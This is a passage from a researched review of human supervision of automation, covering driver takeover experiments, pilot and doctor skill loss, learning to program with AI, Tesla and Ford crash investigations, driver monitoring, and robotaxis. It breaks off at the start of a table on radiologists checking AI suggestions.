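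Average takeover times in these experiments are probably shorter than they would be in a first emergency on a real road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one experimental condition, and people get faster with repeated takeovers. The averages also leave out people who never responded, because they had no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to set a safe warning time, since crashes depend on the few very slow drivers and on what drivers do once they have control.

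### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

With partial automation, a driver may get no request to take back control and has to rely on watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether watching the road is enough for drivers to take over when they need to.

In three experiments, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another vehicle around a test track at up to 70 km/h. The car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds away. The obstacle had been visible a little earlier, through a bend, before the vehicle ahead hid it again.

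| Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instruction to supervise; no reminders | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 16 | Two-page manual; reminders to watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos; reminders to watch the road | 7 |
| 30 | The same class; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

The first experiment showed how quickly drivers can stop supervising the car. Eleven of the 30 drivers looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for more than eight seconds at a time. In the longest lapse, a driver stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the car had stopped, this driver was asked to brake but pressed the accelerator. Only six drivers steered away from the obstacle, and just one of them did so before the car began to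 brake.

In the later experiments, Victor and colleagues added reminders that became more insistent. A driver who looked away too long first got a message on the display. If the inattention continued, a sound or gentle braking followed, depending on the experiment, and in the last experiment the system could announce that it was switching off. The reminders made long glances away rare, and nobody fell asleep, although the drop in reported sleepiness was too small to rule out chance.

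Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in those experiments (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. A reminder to hold the wheel did not help. Of the nine drivers who crashed in the group that got the reminder, seven had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact. The class did not prevent the crashes either, although it had covered the car's inability to detect objects on the road and included an example of a driver having to brake or steer.

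Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realised too late that it would not act. One recalled, "I thought that the car would brake or stop". Drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle.

To avoid the obstacle, a driver had to see it and predict that the car would do nothing. An attentive driver could see it and still expect the car to brake, because during half an hour of smooth driving the car had slowed whenever the vehicle ahead slowed for a bend. Nothing in its behaviour showed that it would treat a bag differently. A driver who waited for the car to brake would discover the mistake only when it didn't, with much of the three seconds already gone.

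A failure earlier in the drive did not reliably correct drivers' expectation. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers let it. Five of the 16 still hit the bag 15 minutes later.

Inattention may also have contributed. In the last experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had glanced away during the final five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Drivers can also look straight at an object without noticing it. And they gave their explanations and trust ratings after the event, when "I trusted the car" was an easy answer.

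The setting may have inflated the crash rate. Researchers sat in the car with the drivers, who knew they were on a test track, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Volvo staff may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. So 28 percent is a poor estimate of the crash rate on real roads, but the result shows that a driver with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel can still fail to act.

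Delays were milder in the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Drivers supervising partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove manually. Most drivers acted ahead of the hazard only when driving manually.

### The same obstacle after a clear request

The Swedish experiment with 9 and 18 seconds of warning repeated Victor's scenario with the inflatable car. The drivers did not have to supervise the automation, but they were asked to take back control at least several seconds before the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed the obstacle. None of the 33 crashed, and neither did any of 15 others who used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and leaves the steering to the driver. In Victor's experiment, eight of 30 drivers had hit the same kind of obstacle.

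People who had been free to look at a phone did better than people who had been watching the road. The request to take over gave the first group time to get ready, and switching off the automation made it clear that they had to act. With no crashes among 33 drivers, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9 percent, but the difference from Victor's result is too large to attribute to chance.

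The earlier request also improved the quality of the takeover without making it faster. If anything, drivers with 18 seconds took slightly longer to switch off the automation, but they steered around the obstacle more gently. Drivers using cruise control had a peak sideways acceleration 1.4 times as high. Drivers with nine seconds steered a little more sharply than the cruise-control group. In Gold's simulator, by contrast, the request and the hazard appeared together, so the time drivers spent reaching for the wheel reduced the time they had for the manoeuvre.

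Other designs have mainly changed how quickly drivers take over or where they look. Sound and vibration shorten takeover time, and reminders keep drivers' eyes on the road. Requests that show the direction of the hazard did not make drivers faster in the meta-analysis, though Zhang and colleagues thought such requests might still help drivers choose a better manoeuvre.

Longer automated drives seem to impair drivers less on a test track than simulator studies had suggested. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 drivers take over near a road-work zone after automated drives of different lengths. Pipkorn's thesis, which includes this experiment, did not confirm the severe delays and poor driving that simulator studies had reported after automation. But a test of 17 people on a closed track is not enough to show that a long automated drive is harmless.

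To request a takeover early, a car also has to identify the problem early. At 70 km/h, a car travels 350 metres in 18 seconds. The obstacle in the experiment was still out of sight at that distance, so the request could come that early only because the researchers knew it was there. A real car could give that much notice of a motorway exit, but often not of a bag hidden by the vehicle ahead.

### The ten-second rule

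UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, a form of conditional driving automation (Level 3). When such a system asks the driver to take back control, it generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop. While the system is on, it must manage all situations, including failures, according to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service.

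Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in the experiments. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, every participant switched off the automation within that time. But drivers may still be looking at the road less than usual for 15 seconds, so a driver can comfortably meet a ten-second deadline and still be poorly prepared to steer.

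The Regulation also requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the request begins. This does not remove the distraction of a handheld phone, which was among the strongest causes of delay in the meta-analysis.

The automatic stop protects best when the driver does nothing, including when the driver has fallen asleep. It protects less when the driver responds quickly but badly, because taking over ends the automation that would have stopped the car. Stopping on a busy motorway also has risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records an amendment, in force since January 2023, that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 360 metres in ten seconds. The amendment also added provisions on lane changes and on the manoeuvre that brings the car to safety.

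Many hazards leave drivers much less time. In an experiment described by iMotions, a research software company, drivers watched a video until the automation handed back control two, five or eight seconds before a hazard. Most drivers given five or eight seconds coped safely. Few given two seconds did, and the Uber car in Tempe gave its driver 0.2 seconds.

Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, braking hard or, where appropriate, steering away without waiting for the driver. This is much safer than a late request to take over, provided the system has detected the hazard. If it has not, it will neither brake nor warn the driver, and a driver who is reading, as the rules allow, is unlikely to look up in time.

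## Studies of skill and knowledge lost through disuse

The drivers in those experiments knew how to brake and steer, though some did so too late. In more skilled work, a person can take over promptly and still be unable to do the job. People often call this deskilling, a word that covers three different problems. The person may have lost a skill through disuse, may never have learned it because they always worked with the automation, or may not know a fact about the machine because nobody disclosed it, as when Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

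| Loss | Comparison that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faded skill | The same person before and after a period of disuse | Practice |
| Unlearned skill | People who learned with the automation and people who learned without it | Teaching that includes unaided work |
| Undisclosed fact | What the machine does and what its manual describes | Telling the person |

Lost skill and missing knowledge require different remedies. Pilots need practice, not just a manual, to regain hand-flying skill, but no amount of practice on an older 737 would have taught them about MCAS.

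### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well but had forgotten much of the procedure.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator for about five hours.

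To test scanning and control, the researchers had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand following the flight director's guidance, then by hand without it. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height or 10 knots from an assigned speed. To test the thinking that flying requires, they took away the flight management computer, which tracks the route, and had pilots navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. They also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally reports them.

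| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold assigned heights during arrival, on autopilot | 1 of 48 |
| Hold assigned heights during arrival, by hand without guidance | 5 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course from the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold height with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
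| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed display was wrong | 15 of 16 |

Only two of the pilots ever practised with all the automation off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was a little rusty at worst. Their navigation was much weaker. Four pilots failed to start a descent that they had read aloud from the chart, and only one completed the whole exercise without a mistake. They had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. They still remembered how the equipment worked, since nearly all of them could tune the beacons.

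The pilots almost always noticed that an instrument looked wrong, but often did not check it against the others. When the airspeed readings were false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose, unlike the pilot of flight 447, but only five added power.

Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots who follow along while the computer navigates may therefore be practising without touching the controls. But correlations among 16 people cannot establish that daydreaming caused the loss of skill, because weaker pilots may daydream more.

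Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the evidence that their skills faded comes from a survey. All 16 remembered thorough training in beacon navigation and none still practised it, which makes fading very likely. The case is weaker for instrument faults, because three of the 16 did not recall much training in them. The test was also harsher than a real flight, because a colleague would normally have spoken up and the second pilot in the simulator was instructed not to.

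### Why a second study found that hand-flying erodes

Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without the flight director, and measured how closely each kept to the ideal path. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who get few landings because they make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or the time since flight school did.

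Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured performance. A pilot who wavers 100 feet either side of the assigned height makes no error by Casner's standard, but would score badly on a measure of average deviation. Casner's study also covered only pilots of one long-haul type and had no group with plenty of recent practice for comparison. Haslbeck and Hörmann had such a group, and enough pilots to detect a modest difference. The two results are consistent if disuse makes hand-flying less precise long before making it unsafe.

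How poor pilots' manual flying appears also depends on the standard used to judge it. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline pilot's licence, which demands more than flying safely.

Pilots do not join fleets at random, so the long-haul group may have differed in other ways, but the link with recent practice is what we would expect if skills fade through disuse. Casner's findings are more worrying for pilots who have to back up automation, because a pilot who flies a slightly imprecise approach usually still lands safely, while one who cannot work out which instrument is wrong may not.

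### The colonoscopy study

A much-quoted case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, then worked with the software on some dates and without it on others. The researchers compared the later examinations done without the software with those from the three months before it was introduced.

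| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

There are several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation. Rates also fell most at the centres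 where they had been highest, as they would if some of those high rates had been luck.

Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain the bottom row of the table. In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points. Here the doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found unaided a few months before, although the difference may have been due to chance. Budzyń's team suggest that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the unaided doctors in those trials had already got worse. A change in the patients would also explain the low figure, because it would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI.

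Even if AI did cause the fall, faded skill may not explain it. These doctors had been practising for 27 years on average, and it would be odd for them to lose so much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. That is closer to complacency carried over from one day to the next, and extra practice would not necessarily fix it.

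Later studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years and found that adenoma detection did not fall in examinations without AI. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

In a more direct test, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, and none of the changes was significant. The seven less experienced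 doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Their rate fell to 36.3 percent after it was removed, which was no clear improvement on their original rate once the analysis allowed for differences between patients.

These results weaken the Polish finding without overturning it. The Norwegian range of uncertainty for experienced doctors still includes a fall of about 5 points. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI had gone altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching back and forth. If doctors lose focus only while AI is around, the effect would show up in Poland but not in Norway. Replying to letters about their study, three members of the Polish team called it hypothesis-generating, which seems fair.

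### Programmers who learn with AI

The doctors and pilots had learned their jobs before the automation arrived. Bainbridge worried about the generation after them. Programming is a convenient field for studying this concern because researchers can teach people something new in an hour.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 experienced programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant that could write complete solutions if asked. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The averages were 0.74 standard deviations apart, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of the other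 group. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when checking a machine's work. On average, using AI did not save a significant amount of time.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent in the three patterns that involved asking for explanations or about concepts, and from 24 to 39 percent in the three where people relied on AI to write or repair the code. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

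In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) measured learning and forgetting separately. Fifty-five computer science students wrote three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, then answered questions about the work immediately and again 48 hours later.

| Average score | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 89% | 69% |
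| Recall straight away | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT group did not forget significantly faster. They knew less from the start, so the gap came from learning less. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to remember if ChatGPT wrote them, so the gap in general programming skill may be smaller.

AI help does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people, some of whom had earlier had access to an AI assistant, took a supervised test without help. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for explanations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, by contrast, unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly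 among those who had asked for solutions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own, though the study covered only six doctors.

There is less evidence about effects over several years. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, so the study relied on signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, losing about 6 percent of the average gain in rating. Those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Users may also solve more problems at the first attempt because they choose easier ones,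 so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

### Practice and the regulators' advice

Practice should restore a faded skill, but the evidence for this in pilots is mostly indirect. Haslbeck and Hörmann found that more practised pilots flew better, and recommended giving long-haul crews extra training or more frequent periods of short-haul flying. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even computer-based simulators can help pilots maintain their procedural skills. A stronger test would measure the skills of rusty pilots, give half of them practice and then measure everyone again.

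Practice also has to exercise the right skill. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in training handled the three faults no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Following the flight director by hand exercises manual control but leaves out much of the instrument scanning. It also did not guarantee better flying in the simulator, where pilots who had abandoned an approach missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and only 2 of 32 without it.

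US limits on pilot inactivity reflect the difference between manual skill and memory. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. These limits apply to time away from flying, so they don't cover an airline pilot who spends every week watching an autopilot.

The FAA addressed that gap in January 2013 with a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in training. EASA gave similar advice the same year. Both were recommendations, so airlines could decide how much practice to allow. Doctors have proposed something similar. In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called for scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI, and for hospitals to separately track doctors' results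 with and without it.

The FAA suggested that pilots practice flying by hand during quiet periods of a flight and outside the band from about 29,000 to 41,000 feet. Aircraft in that band fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and rely on autopilots to hold their altitude. Flight 447 was in the band, at 35,000 feet, when it lost its autopilot. Pilots who follow the advice will get better at flying approaches by hand, but they still need a simulator to practice for the conditions of that flight.

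## Field studies of people who supervise automation every day

Airlines can give pilots time to practise without automation, but the owner of a partly automated car usually learns on their own to supervise it, over months of ordinary driving. Crash investigations, cameras inside cars and insurance claims show some of what drivers learn.

### A driver who knew about the fault

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Uber crash in Tempe, a driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 (partial) driving automation, in a Model X heading south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Near a left-hand exit, the car moved into the paved wedge between the exit lane and the main road. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died.

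The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot's limitations, which led it to steer into the wedge, and the driver's failure to respond. A game on his phone had probably distracted him, and he relied too heavily on the automation. The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver also contributed, as did the crash cushion in front of the barrier, which the state had not repaired after an earlier collision wrecked it.

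The driver already knew about this fault. Days before the crash, Autopilot had steered towards the same spot and he had corrected it in time, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. He had told relatives that it had happened there several times. He therefore had the kind of specific knowledge that the first 737 MAX crew lacked, and he had shown that he could act on it, but he was not paying attention on the last trip.

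His earlier corrections became public because investigators were examining a fatal crash. When a driver makes such a correction and gets home safely, there is usually no public record of it.

### Two crashes with a camera facing the driver

The Tesla in Mountain View monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that happened despite this camera monitoring.

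On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, much as the lead vehicle did in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1 to 1.6 seconds each time, and at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each time.

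BlueCruise gave its first alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and even a very short glance at the road restarted the count. The software therefore classed the driver as attentive, although he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash and had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before it.

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, asks for a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. The count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A system built to this standard would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again before the impact, but he had gone back to the screen after two earlier alerts.

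Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone, but the camera system recorded her as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators found that the system could not distinguish between a driver watching the road and one looking at an object in the same line of sight.

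The cars' automatic emergency braking did not activate in either crash. The NTSB concluded that the system probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed in the dark. BlueCruise, the emergency braking and the distracted driver all failed in the same situation, so counting them as three independent barriers would have badly overstated the protection.

A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Above that speed, the system must activate but doesn't have to prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that if such a system had begun braking at the same distance in the San Antonio crash, it could have cut the impact speed from 74 to about 39 mph. In one study of rear-end collisions, the chance of serious or fatal injury was about 76 percent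 at the higher speed and less than 1 percent at the lower speed.

### Nearly a thousand Tesla crashes

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has looked at far more crashes in less depth. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 377 of them, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not relevant, or the evidence was unclear. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

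For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

So more than half of the drivers had at least five seconds. NHTSA also had records of how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks.

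NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, which is probably true of most of them. But late braking does not prove that a driver was looking away. Some of Victor's drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake, and a crash record would look much the same for them as for drivers who had looked away.

In another 111 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident and without noticing, while the car went on controlling its speed. NHTSA studied 55 of these closely and found that 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds of the steering switching off. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves, so drivers could adjust the steering without ending the assistance.

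In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of them have the new software. The software's effect is less clear. According to Fortune (2024), investigators told Tesla in May 2024 that they could find no difference between the warnings before and after the recall. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes.

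More recent inquiries concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can also obey traffic signals and change lanes but still requires an attentive driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. The same glare may also impair the view of a driver who does get a warning. Tesla estimated that an improved detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

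NHTSA is also investigating more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD. In September 2026, a congressman asked the government to act on 43 videos that seem to show drivers asleep in moving Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos don't show how common this is.

The number of crash investigations is just as hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of Teslas with driver assistance since 2016. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, noted that parts of the federal records were redacted. A report that a system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, investigators found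 that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

### What drivers learn in a month

Researchers from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, have lent people instrumented cars to see how their habits change. In one study, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers corrected these figures, reported in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after finding errors in how they had coded the video.

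A larger study followed 29 people in the same model for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two of the three groups of drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, who did a lot of highway driving, were distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used the system, throughout the month. Complacency can therefore grow gradually, but some drivers seem to become complacent almost as soon as they start using the system.

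MIT researchers also recorded where Tesla drivers looked. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. According to ScienceAlert, 22 percent of drivers' glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent with it off. Most of the glances with Autopilot on were at the car's large central screen.

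Drivers' behavior can change as soon as they switch the system on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports that 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways looked down more and drove with their hands off the wheel more immediately after engaging Autopilot. This change is too sudden to be a vigilance decrement. The owners seem to have learned to drive differently when Autopilot is on.

### Reminders and lockouts

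Cars with partial automation remind inattentive drivers to pay attention, and some eventually turn the automation off. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people who had never used such a system adapted to these measures during a month with a Tesla Model 3. If the car did not detect enough force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent message, then added increasingly insistent sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

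The 14 drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent, but drivers had not become more attentive. The rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent, and drivers spent more time looking away and doing other things around each reminder. They had learned to keep the warnings from escalating by applying force to the wheel, which was what the sensor measured.

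Only 72 reminders escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so repeated lockouts did not quickly change that driver's behaviour. Across the group, though, lockouts became rarer, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that strong safeguards could lead drivers to behave more safely. In an IIHS survey described by CBT News, about 40 percent of regular users of Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart.

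Cameras measure attention more directly than wheel sensors do, but their quality varies. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. Ford's came very close, but the San Antonio crash happened in a Ford. The tests checked for obvious inattention, such as looking down, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing up.

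### Looking for a safety gain

If partial automation helped drivers more than it distracted them, cars that have it should crash less. Researchers have to separate its effect from that of automatic emergency braking, which usually comes with it and works even when the driver isn't paying attention.

Edmunds reports that among BMW and Mini cars, a package with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control reduced insurance claims for damage to other people's property by 25 percent. A package that also included lane centring, which made the car Level 2, reduced them by almost the same amount. The IIHS also compared police-reported crash rates for BMWs and Nissans. According to the NTSB, the apparent advantage of cars with partial automation disappeared after researchers allowed for factors such as better headlights. Studies continue to find benefits from emergency braking and similar features,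 most recently in Mazdas (Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026)).

This is evidence against a large safety gain, but it cannot rule out a small gain or loss. As IIHS points out, insurance claims do not record whether the system was in use or what kind of road the car was on. If drivers use partial automation mainly on highways, any effect there would be hard to see among thousands of low-speed collisions in town.

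Comparing crashes per mile with the system on and off creates a different problem, because drivers choose when to use it. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in town. Highways account for 90 percent of the miles driven with the system on, but only 30 percent of the miles driven with it off. The crash rate would then be 1.3 per million miles with the system on and 3.1 with it off.

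| | Highway miles | Town miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| System off | 30% | 70% | 3.1 |

The useless system appears to prevent 58 percent of crashes. Researchers can correct for the type of road if they know it, but drivers may also switch the system on when traffic is light, or off when they feel uneasy. The people who buy such systems may differ from other drivers too.

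Even the count of crashes is unreliable. US carmakers must report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, while nine other companies reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from a post on an online forum. Tesla also misses some crashes, because it mostly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag or similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag.

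### Taking the person out of the driving seat

Carmakers disagree about whether conditional driving automation (Level 3) is worth selling. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 system because of costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. Two months later, General Motors announced one for 2028.

Robotaxi companies aim to do without a driver. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service there with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

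Nobody in such a car can take over the steering or braking in the usual way. Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff, who typically give guidance when a car's software cannot work out what to do. This can help when a car is stuck behind roadworks and there is time to wait for advice. But remote staff see the road mainly through the car's own sensors, and if they step in only when the car signals for help, they cannot catch a hazard the car has failed to detect. They are therefore a weaker check on failures like the one in Tempe than an attentive person in the driver's seat.

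Outsiders have little evidence on how well companies manage the people who monitor test cars. The NTSB found that the safety reports developers send to NHTSA are voluntary, that NHTSA does not evaluate them, and that many contain little meaningful technical information.

### People who check AI

Many people now supervise software that gives advice or takes actions on a computer. In a 2023 experiment published in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

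| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
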